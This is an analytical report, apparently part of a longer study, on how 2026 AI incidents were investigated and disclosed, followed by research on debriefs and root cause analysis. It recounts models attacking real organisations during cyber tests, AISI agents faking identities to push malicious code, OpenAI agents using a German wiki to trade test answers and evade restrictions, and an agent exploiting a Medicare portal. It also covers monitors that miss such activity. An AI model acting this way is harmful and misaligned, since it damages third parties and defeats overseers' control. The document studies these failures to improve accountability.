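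OpenAI had legitimate reasons to worry about the messages. A company should preserve what its staff tell outside investigators, and nobody can check either side's account if the messages disappear. Also, while Greenblatt was investigating the breach for METR, he was urging AI companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning, the subject of the suspected leak. A single conversation with him could have covered both subjects. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

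These facts fit a justified dismissal, a pretext or a clumsy search for a leaker. Balesni himself said he hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that a company can have legal and ethical reasons not to explain why it dismissed someone, even when the dismissal was right.

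The dismissals can discourage witnesses whichever explanation is true, and investigators like METR depend heavily on staff who volunteer information. An engineer at OpenAI knows that a colleague who worked closely with METR lost his job, but not which of his actions was the offence, so her safest response is to tell investigators less. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders, and Wang worries that employees will be too frightened to tell auditors "what's really going on". Nobody has measured this effect, and Korbak and Wang both have an interest in the dispute, but their prediction fits the fall in reporting among air traffic controllers after prosecutors became involved.

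### Whistleblower protection

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, though it would not protect everything they might tell METR. Their employer may not retaliate against them for reporting a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

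However, the Act protects reports only if they are made to the state Attorney General, federal authorities, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect reports to a private evaluator, even if the company invited the evaluator in. An engineer could therefore be protected if she told the Attorney General that managers had ignored a dangerous alert, but not if she told only METR.

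Korbak and Balesni warned people inside the company, so some of their warnings may have reached a protected recipient. Both would still have to show that they reasonably believed there was a specific and substantial danger, and a warning that future model designs could weaken monitoring may be too general. None of the three appears to have brought a claim under the Act.

Companies could fill part of this gap themselves when they invite investigators, by agreeing in writing which channels staff should use, which subjects are confidential, and that nobody will suffer for answering questions honestly. In their letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three researchers asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Anthropic went some way towards such rules in October, when it agreed to give METR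 staff "employee-like access" and told employees to share information with them except in certain categories, such as model architectures. This makes it clearer what employees may say, but does not guarantee that they will keep their jobs if what they say embarrasses the company.

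## Breaches during tests run with contractors

In the Hugging Face case, one company controlled the agents, the test environment and most of the evidence. Responsibility is harder to trace when a laboratory hires another company to run its tests. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. All three happened during tests with Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that had about 35 employees, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, a Romanian article based on CNBC's reporting. OpenAI, Meta and Google had also had breaches in Irregular's tests. The test machines had an internet connection that they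 should not have had, so the models did not have to escape.

### Four laboratories and one supplier

The fullest early account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). As in ExploitGym, each model had to find a flag, in this case by breaking into a fictional organisation's systems. Anthropic's prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Three models went on to attack real systems:

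- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. It obtained credentials and reached a database of real records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

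Anthropic halted all its cyber tests on 23 July and notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed the intrusion. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic discovered that its first search had missed some records, and it identified a fourth incident in them.

| Company | When it happened | How the company learned of it | Public disclosure | Cause the company gave |
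|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | Its own search, 24 July | 30 July | A "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a "misconfiguration" |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Its own search, August | September | A "misconfiguration", and misaligned behaviour by its models |
| Meta | May, by press accounts | From Irregular, late July | 5 August | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
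| Google | May | From Irregular, late July | 18 September | Confirmed that the breaches were inadvertent |

Meta's model broke into one outside company, and Google's Gemini broke into three. According to the timeline in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Google confirmed the breaches about seven weeks after Irregular had told it about them. Irregular then confirmed that all four laboratories' breaches were part of the same issue. Until then, the public had heard of apparently separate failures. Constantin argues that one badly configured environment is a story about managing a supplier, whereas four laboratories losing control of four models would be a story about what models can do.

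Members of Congress were sceptical of Anthropic's account of how it found the breaches. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar objected that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. The criticism is fair because Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the earliest breach had gone unnoticed for about six months. But the affected organisations had not noticed the breaches either, and might never have found out without Anthropic's search.

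### What the companies' words imply

"Misunderstanding" and "misconfiguration" suggest different faults. In a misunderstanding, two parties hold different beliefs, as when a tester leaves the internet connected on purpose while the client thinks it is off. They could prevent this by agreeing on the set-up in writing. A misconfiguration is a setting that nobody intended, and the remedy is to test the connection before each run.

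Anthropic wrote that the models had internet access because of "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", but later in the same post it wrote that neither company had known about the misconfiguration. Both can be true if each company thought the other was responsible for closing the connection, but Anthropic does not say so. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, is similarly unclear. The company writes that it made internet access available unintentionally, but also that realistic tests sometimes need such access, and it promises better documentation to prevent "future misunderstandings".

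Meta blamed its supplier more directly. It told Reuters that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given its model internet access (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). OpenAI attributed its case to "a testing-environment misconfiguration" in tests that Irregular was running (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*).

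Anthropic came closest to accepting responsibility. Citing the practice of blameless postmortems, it said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The words "as if" make this a promise about repairs, not an admission of fault. It is a sensible basis for prevention because it gives Anthropic no excuse to wait for Irregular, but it doesn't settle who should compensate the affected organisations. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the companies would say whether those organisations were considering legal action.

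### How the work divided the safeguards

The contracts do not appear to be public, but Anthropic's and Irregular's statements show roughly who controlled what.

| Safeguard | Who controlled it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | Irregular, which ran the environment | The machines could reach the internet |
| Choice of target | Irregular | One fictional name matched a real web address |
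| Instructions to the model | Anthropic wrote that there was no internet access; Irregular supplied target details | Neither specified which systems were off limits |
| Filters that block cyberattacks | Anthropic | Anthropic had left them off to measure the models' full ability |
| Live monitoring | Either company could have done it | Nobody noticed and stopped the attacks |

Each company can therefore truthfully say that the other was responsible for a missing safeguard. Anthropic can say that a sealed network would have prevented every breach. Irregular can reply that Anthropic's prompt contained a false statement and set no limits on where the model could search. It can also cite Anthropic's assessment that its usual filters would have blocked the attacks.

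These claims don't contradict each other, because one working safeguard might have been enough. The danger is that each company relies on the other's safeguard instead of adding its own. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Irregular ran that environment, and Anthropic did not adequately check it.

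### How Anthropic changed its view of the models

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its main evidence was the models' chains of thought, in which they repeatedly described real systems as part of the simulation. The company also found grounds for "cautious optimism" in the behaviour of its newest model, which had stopped without being told to.

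In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that withdrew much of this. The company now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

The new evidence came from restarting the models at chosen points in the original runs, sometimes with altered information. Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour when Anthropic gave it stronger hints that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model, which had prompted the earlier optimism, kept attacking in most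 of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

The September assessment also described more serious harm. In July, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.7 gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of data. In September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Some outside commentary went furthest in clearing the models of blame. AzerNEWS's *Israeli cyber firm blamed for AI hacking breaches* relays a claim by the publication Effort that Anthropic and Irregular "bear all of the responsibility". This may be right as a moral judgement, since companies can answer for their decisions and, as far as anyone knows, models cannot, but it is an incomplete account of the causes. Closing the internet connection would have prevented these breaches, but a model that disregards signs that its target is real could do similar harm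 wherever it has legitimate internet access.

### An evaluator's report on itself

Mythos 5 did behave this way in a test where the internet connection was deliberate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran that test itself, so it could not blame a contractor. It published its *Incident Report* on 4 August, a week after discovering what had happened.

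The institute had run seven models on two simulated networks, for 122 runs in total. In 10 runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The difference is hard to interpret because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

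In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that several attempts had come close to succeeding and had been stopped by human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

AISI's security staff discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. They stopped all the runs within an hour. The breaches in Irregular's tests went unnoticed for much longer, but AISI was partly lucky that the agent used a conspicuous route.

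The institute's admissions are specific:

- It had opened the internet connection on purpose and switched off the developers' filters.
- It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.
- It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.
- It had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people.
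- Errors in some prompts had led agents to believe that they could not solve the task within its intended limits.

AISI did not use the faulty prompts to excuse the agents, because agents in some other runs behaved the same way even with the instructions they needed. It announced tighter network controls, a rule that staff must justify internet access, live monitoring, checks that each task is solvable and an audit of past tests.

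Parts of the report are self-congratulatory. AISI describes the behaviour as exactly what it exists to uncover "in a controlled evaluation", although its agents were contacting members of the public who had not agreed to take part. But the report also gives counts, dates and model names that readers can use to challenge that description.

### Irregular's explanation

Irregular's August post contains far less of this information. The company examined one incident in detail, the clash between the fictional name and a real web address, and attributed it to "human oversight". It also wrote that the address was not widely known, and that new addresses can appear after engineers design a test. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that these are three different explanations. Irregular's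 promise to keep rechecking names would directly address only the third. Woodward also noted that the post gave no dates and named nobody responsible for the repairs, so outsiders could not check it.

Two of Irregular's claims conflict with other companies' accounts. Irregular wrote that the issue came from a single test scenario, but Anthropic's first three incidents each involved a different scenario. Irregular's description fits the name clash but not the malicious package. Irregular also said it had waited until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, but Google had not yet done so. Elsewhere in the post, it more cautiously wrote "some of the relevant parties".

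Confidentiality may explain part of this. On 7 August Irregular declined to tell Martin whether other clients were affected, and a small company with a few very large customers can hardly disclose their incidents on its own. Confidentiality also makes a contractor easy to blame, because it may be unable to defend itself without exposing a client.

### Whether Irregular was a scapegoat

Irregular had the authority to close the connection and could have found out that it was open. It says that clients usually want results within 48 to 72 hours, and that the breaches occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. These are good reasons why someone reading the logs might have missed an attack, but much weaker reasons for not checking whether a machine could reach the internet, which does not require reading logs. The fault also persisted for months, so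 a tight deadline on one test cannot explain it. Irregular was responsible, under the first part of the working test, for the network and the choice of target, but not for Anthropic's prompt or the missing filters.

Under the substitution test, Irregular's weak monitoring is partly excusable because the problem was common across the field. AISI also lacked live monitoring designed for its tests, and Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards. Irregular has less of an excuse on the network. AISI knew that its connection was open, but a competent tester running a supposedly sealed environment should have checked that it was sealed. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that Irregular should have solved its monitoring problem before selling tests. By that standard, its customers should also have asked about monitoring before buying them.

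The laboratories differ on the third part of the test, whether inquiry continued. Anthropic then examined its own monitoring, prompts and training, so it did not make Irregular a scapegoat. Meta named Irregular and said it was investigating, but does not appear to have published any findings. If Meta stops there, its customers will know what its supplier did wrong but not why Meta failed to notice. Google has not publicly blamed Irregular, but does not appear to have published an account of its own part.

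### The repairs and who has checked them

After the incidents, Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. Both had resumed under new rules by 31 August. Outside testers must keep the environment off the internet by default, verify this before each evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable and state which systems are in scope. They must also monitor each run and end it if the model leaves that scope.

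One rule for prompts is that testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the network, the instruction still applies, but the factual claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

Most of these duties fall on the contractor. Anthropic follows the same rules internally and promised in July to monitor more of its test records and check its suppliers more rigorously. Unless it carries out those checks well, it will only have written down what it expects of contractors, without adding a second safeguard.

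Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. A separate monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. METR had a similar problem with the analysis agents it used in the Hugging Face investigation. In a simulated test that Anthropic built to resemble the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent. Network controls and monitoring are therefore still necessary with the newer models.

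Irregular has cut off all internet access for the models it tests, Semafor reported. This removes the immediate danger but makes the tests somewhat less realistic, since real attackers use the internet. Irregular has promised a white paper on how to run such tests safely.

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. AISI also planned a METR review of its own incident and was still discussing the scope when it published its report.

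METR has published two other reviews of Anthropic that readers could mistake for this one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's own risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research was separate from METR's inquiry into the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. As of mid-November 2026, no outsider appears to have published a check of the repairs at Anthropic, Irregular or AISI.

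## Incidents disclosed late: a German wiki and Australia's Medicare portal

Anthropic found its breaches only because it went back through old test records. No review begins until someone does that or an outsider notices something odd, and in the meantime nobody preserves evidence, questions staff or warns the people affected. The developer usually holds the records of what its agents did, so it can often decide when an inquiry begins.

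Two of OpenAI's incidents from May and June 2026 did not become public until September. Outsiders found the first on an old German website. OpenAI found the second in the systems of an Australian government agency, but the news moved slowly through both the company and the government.

### What outsiders found on the wiki

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. It was 25 years old and largely inactive when AI agents began filling it with messages, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader who now researches AI, found the messages in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised behaviour by agents. Reuters reported their findings on 4 September.

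The researchers counted more than 15,000 edits from May and June, in which agents traded answers to a timed test and methods for evading OpenAI's restrictions and hiding their activity. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents created backups. One agent noticed that the deletions ran in alphabetical order and directed the others to a page whose name began with "ZZZ", as Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* recounts.

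The researchers suspected OpenAI because about half the usernames seemed to refer to the company, much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had visited the site after the activity. The first two clues were weak on their own, since anyone can choose a username or rent space on Azure. OpenAI then acknowledged that the agents were its own, according to *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026).

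Fortune (2026) reported that these agents, unlike the ones that broke into Hugging Face, had permission to use the web. A monitor that looked only for sandbox escapes would therefore have missed them. Outsiders later found agent activity on 12 more websites, some of it from before May and some from after June. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers joining the search.

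Unlike METR, Von Arx and Slade Byrd did not need OpenAI's permission to investigate or publish their findings. But they had no access to the agents' chains of thought. They could see only what the agents had posted on the wiki, so they could not tell what instructions the agents had or whether anyone at OpenAI was watching.

### What OpenAI knew about the wiki

OpenAI officials knew about the wiki weeks before Reuters published its story but kept quiet while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach, according to people familiar with the matter cited in La Nación's *Agentes de IA de OpenAI secuestraron un sitio web alemán*, a Spanish version of the Reuters report. Some OpenAI researchers wanted to investigate a wider pattern of agent activity. Four people told Reuters that efforts to broaden the inquiry met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers.

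OpenAI's spokesperson replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." This denial differs slightly from what the four people alleged, since lawyers could have supported an inquiry into the wiki and still opposed a broader one. They could also have asked staff to work through outside counsel to keep the results privileged, which researchers might have taken as resistance. Internal messages could show which account is right, but neither side has published any.

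The company also argued that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that breach. This is a reasonable limit for a technical account of one attack. But OpenAI's report of 26 August attributed the breach to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of causes, including messages between agents. If the company already knew that other agents had built a second message board that spring, readers needed that information to judge how rare the combination was. Based on Reuters' "weeks", OpenAI probably knew in August, though not certainly before the 26th.

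The disclosure led the European Union to look into the incident as well. It was doing so by 8 September, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). The EU could have started earlier if OpenAI had disclosed the incident sooner.

### From the Medicare breach to the prime minister's office

The Australian case has a better public record of who knew what, because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age compiled a timeline from these messages in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

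Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The portal's server would carry out instructions sent through its public page, with no account or password. The agent used this flaw to read parts of internal files, list others and create a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

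| Period in 2026 | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach, and Services Australia did not know of it |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew but did not tell Australia |
| 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours | OpenAI's email sat unnoticed in an inbox for public tip-offs |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia assessed the email and confirmed the flaw |
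| 15 to about 19 September | About 4 days | The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber and AI safety bodies |

OpenAI discovered the breach during a retrospective search of "billions" of agent runs, so some of the first delay is understandable. The company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That delay is harder to defend. OpenAI was right to check its facts, but it could have sent a short warning first and the details later. Services Australia's testers confirmed in September that the flaw was still there, so anyone else who found it could have used it during those 29 days.

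OpenAI may also have missed a chance to tell a minister in person. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice of the breach, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. No public evidence shows that Altman knew of the breach when they met.

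The form of the warning probably caused more delay. OpenAI wrote to an address where members of the public report security weaknesses, and described a "security vulnerability" that its model had "identified". The email listed what the model had read, but it opened like a researcher's bug report. Four days later the agency's head of cybersecurity was still telling colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". The Guardian later revealed that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email. That was embarrassing, but the choice of inbox did more harm, because a call to the national cyber agency would have reached someone able to act.

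Services Australia then added its own delays. Its security operations centre works around the clock, but staff checked the tip-off inbox only once a day and missed the email on 10 September. They began assessing it on Friday afternoon and did not start checking the flaw itself until Monday. The email came from a major AI company that said its own model had read files on a government server, and that offered a briefing and evidence. It made sense to test the claim, since a public inbox presumably attracts many false reports, but staff could have alerted the National Cyber Security Coordinator on Friday while they checked. Instead, the coordinator, the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email, and about four days after the agency confirmed the flaw.

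Those nine days are about a tenth of the three months between the breach and the news reaching senior offices, so Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had good grounds to say that OpenAI had taken "way too long". The government's delay still deserves attention because it came after someone had reported the problem. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, later said that AI had cut the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it to about 10 hours, and by that measure checking the inbox once a day is too slow.

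### The hearing on 6 October

Albanese announced the breach in late September, and OpenAI published an apology on the 29th. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and described new internal measures for dealing with rogue agents, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that the company conceded its initial responses "fell short".

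OpenAI and Anthropic also told parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. They acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report a breach, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI's new internal process for reporting safety issues is no substitute for such a law, because the company can change it at any time.

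### A government reviewing its own response

The government commissioned a rapid review in September. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, a taskforce was to examine the breach and assess whether existing government processes suited cyber incidents involving AI, whether anyone had broken the law, and whether the law needed to change. The review therefore covered the government's conduct as well as OpenAI's.

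The government was reviewing its own conduct. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran the review with five other bodies. One was Services Australia, which had run the vulnerable portal and been slow to read the email. Two others, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute, had learned of the breach late. All three had knowledge that the review needed, as Uber's head of system safety did in the Tempe investigation, but an independent board wrote the conclusions in that case.

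On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, but it did not publish the findings. Marles said the unpublished report showed that Australia's cyber defences were very good, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). However, HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* refers to findings that the agency's security did not meet current best practice. HeadTopics mostly reposts other outlets' stories and does not say whose findings these were. Still, the portal was outdated, and the minister responsible for it had already asked staff to move its data to a newer system.

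Without the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers asked why staff checked the inbox once a day, or why confirmation of the flaw took another four days to reach senior offices. Albanese suggested that national security prevented publication. That could justify withholding details of weaknesses in government systems, but is a poor reason to withhold the dates on which officials notified one another. The government released many of those dates two weeks later, when a senator asked for them. Its statement on the recommendations had called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", and a reader who saw only that statement would have had little reason to ask about the government's role.

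### Australia's planned rules

The recommendations do not themselves oblige anyone to report anything. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that they set neither a reporting rule nor a start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, including a regulator that could impose significant penalties. Three recommendations bear directly on late disclosure:

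- Recommendation 3 asks the government to consider mandatory reporting, within a fixed time, of incidents such as misaligned behaviour and cyber breaches by agents.
- Recommendation 4 asks it to explore ways of encouraging timely reports of incidents and near misses, for example by protecting those who make them.
- Recommendation 8 asks officials to consider criminal penalties, including a new offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm.

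The effect of a reporting deadline depends on when the countdown starts. A three-day deadline counted from the Medicare breach would have passed on 22 June, seven weeks before OpenAI's first known record of the incident. Counted from that record, it would have fallen on 15 August at the latest, almost four weeks before OpenAI sent its email. If the three days started only once the company had finished validating the facts, OpenAI might have met the deadline, because it says it spent those weeks validating them. The company's first record is the most useful starting point, since a company cannot report what it does not know but can easily prolong its checks.

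Even that rule would give companies a reason not to search for past incidents, because the clock would start only once they learned of one. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old runs. The government is also considering duties to identify serious risks and allow independent evaluation, which could reduce this problem if they covered past agent activity as well as new models.

Recommendations 4 and 8 work against each other, because a developer that searches its records and reports what it finds may be giving prosecutors evidence that it failed to take reasonable steps. The AI researcher Toby Walsh supports criminal liability anyway, arguing that fines are too small to matter to such wealthy companies. Lawmakers could keep both recommendations by barring prosecutors from using the report itself as evidence, while still letting investigators gather other evidence, and by treating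 concealment as the more serious offence.

The Australian Federal Police told parliament's inquiry that they had not investigated the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics states that the agent broke no current law. But Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked him about this, and no court has considered it.

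## Whether debriefs and reviews prevent repeats

Australia's recommendations, like most of the action plans that followed the breaches of 2026, are based on the assumption that an organisation that finds out what went wrong is less likely to repeat it. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption, mainly in hospitals and training exercises. Some of their studies measure learning, such as what people know after a debrief, and others measure performance, such as how well a team handles its next exercise, but few count accidents.

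### What debriefs improve

The evidence is strongest for debriefs. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, pooled 46 samples covering 2,136 people or teams and compared performance with and without debriefs. On average, performance was 0.67 standard deviations higher with debriefs (d = 0.67). The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread.

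If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.67 means that the average debriefed team does better than about 75 per cent of teams that had no debrief. A randomly chosen debriefed team would outscore a randomly chosen team without a debrief about 68 per cent of the time. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this effect an improvement of about 25 per cent, and later papers, including Muñoz et al. (2022), repeat the figure. It matches the move from the 50th to the 75th percentile, which is not the same as a 25 per cent rise in scores. If teams without a debrief averaged 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, debriefed teams would average about 67, a rise of 11 per cent.

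| Samples in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's analysis | Number | Effect (d) | Where the average debriefed person or team would rank among those without a debrief |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | 0.67 | 75th percentile |
| Without three extreme results | 43 | 0.54 | 71st |
| Simulated tasks | 40 | 0.70 | 76th |
| Real work | 6 | 0.56 | 71st |
| With a facilitator | 34 | 0.75 | 77th |
| Without a facilitator | 2 | 0.25 | 60th |

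Studies that relied on subjective ratings found a larger average effect (1.07) than those that used objective measures (0.58), so the lower figure is the safer estimate. Many of the studies did not randomly assign people to debriefs. Some compared teams only with their own earlier scores, which practice alone could have raised. But the 17 samples with a separate control group showed a similar effect, 0.72, so practice is unlikely to explain most of the result.

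Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, pooled 61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found a larger effect of 0.79, which would put the average debriefed participant at about the 79th percentile. However, they combined several kinds of outcome, which QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies, lists as attitudes, knowledge, teamwork and task performance. The larger number therefore covers learning as well as performance, and neither analysis reports an effect on accidents.

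Both analyses found that debriefs work better when the discussion matches the goal, for example when a whole team discusses how to improve the team. In Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's analysis, facilitated debriefs appeared three times as effective as the others, but only two samples lacked a facilitator. Keiser and Arthur, by contrast, found that team debriefs worked best when the team led them. *Within-team debriefing vs. instructor-led debriefing for simulation-based education* (Boet, Bould and colleagues, 2013) tested 40 operating-room teams in simulated crises. Teams that debriefed themselves improved about as much as teams with an instructor, so an organisation can hold a useful debrief without hiring a facilitator. Keiser and Arthur also found that objective records of the event helped, whereas Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found almost no benefit from video and similar aids.

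### How far exercises resemble incidents

Most of the evidence on debriefs comes from training. *The Comparative Effectiveness of After-Action Reviews* (Jarrett, 2012), for example, reports an experiment with 492 undergraduates in teams of four. In such studies, people usually repeat a similar task soon after the debrief, while they still remember the discussion. A company's next serious incident may come a year later, and by then the company may have replaced both the staff and the model. The designer of an exercise also knows what the team should have done, whereas reviewers of a real incident have to work that out.

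Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted a session as a debrief only if it was meant to help people improve and was not punitive. Their results therefore cannot show how well a debrief works when the dispatcher at the parcel company is talking to a manager who may fire her. Their paper cites research on staff appraisals in which people who expected punishment became defensive and shared less.

A 2013 review by Couper and colleagues, as cited in *Rapid Response After-Action Review*, found that structured debriefs after life-threatening emergencies improved resuscitation and patients' short-term outcomes. Patient outcomes are more direct evidence of preventing harm than test scores are. But the finding may not carry over to the OpenAI incident, because resuscitation teams repeat the same procedure many times, while OpenAI's staff had never dealt with hundreds of agents cooperating on a break-in.

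A debrief may also change what people do without changing the system. The parcel company's dispatchers might handle the next flood of alerts better, but the agent could still cancel 900 deliveries until an engineer removed that ability.

### Root cause analysis in hospitals

The evidence for reviews meant to change equipment and procedures is much weaker. Hospitals mostly use root cause analysis, a family of methods for reconstructing an incident and choosing corrective actions. Since 1997, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has required it after the most serious events. Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, write that no trial has examined whether the process works. In the popular "five whys" technique, reviewers keep asking why until they reach an underlying cause. Card (2016), in *The problem with '5 whys'*, writes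 that the technique's popularity does not come from any evidence that it is effective.

Kellogg's team read 302 root cause analyses from one 750-bed teaching hospital in New York State, covering 2001 to 2008. Reviewers had proposed solutions in only 106. They had closed the rest after deciding that staff had met the standard of care and that no action was needed. Whether staff met the standard is a question about accountability, and answering it can end a learning review too early. As the Moerdijk explosion showed, a system can cause harm even when every safety device in it works as designed.

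When the hospital's reviewers proposed solutions, they most often chose training (20 per cent), a change of process (19.6 per cent) or a reminder of existing policy (15.2 per cent). After surgeons left a sponge inside a patient, one team concluded that the hospital's counting policy was "effective as written despite this occurrence" and proposed re-emphasising it at staff meetings. Surgeons continued to leave objects in patients throughout the eight years, although the hospital reviewed each case.

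Kellogg and colleagues blame the repeats on the quality of the solutions. They may be right, but their data can't establish it. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so some repeats were likely even if the reviews had halved the risk. They had no comparison hospital and did not report whether the rate of these errors fell.

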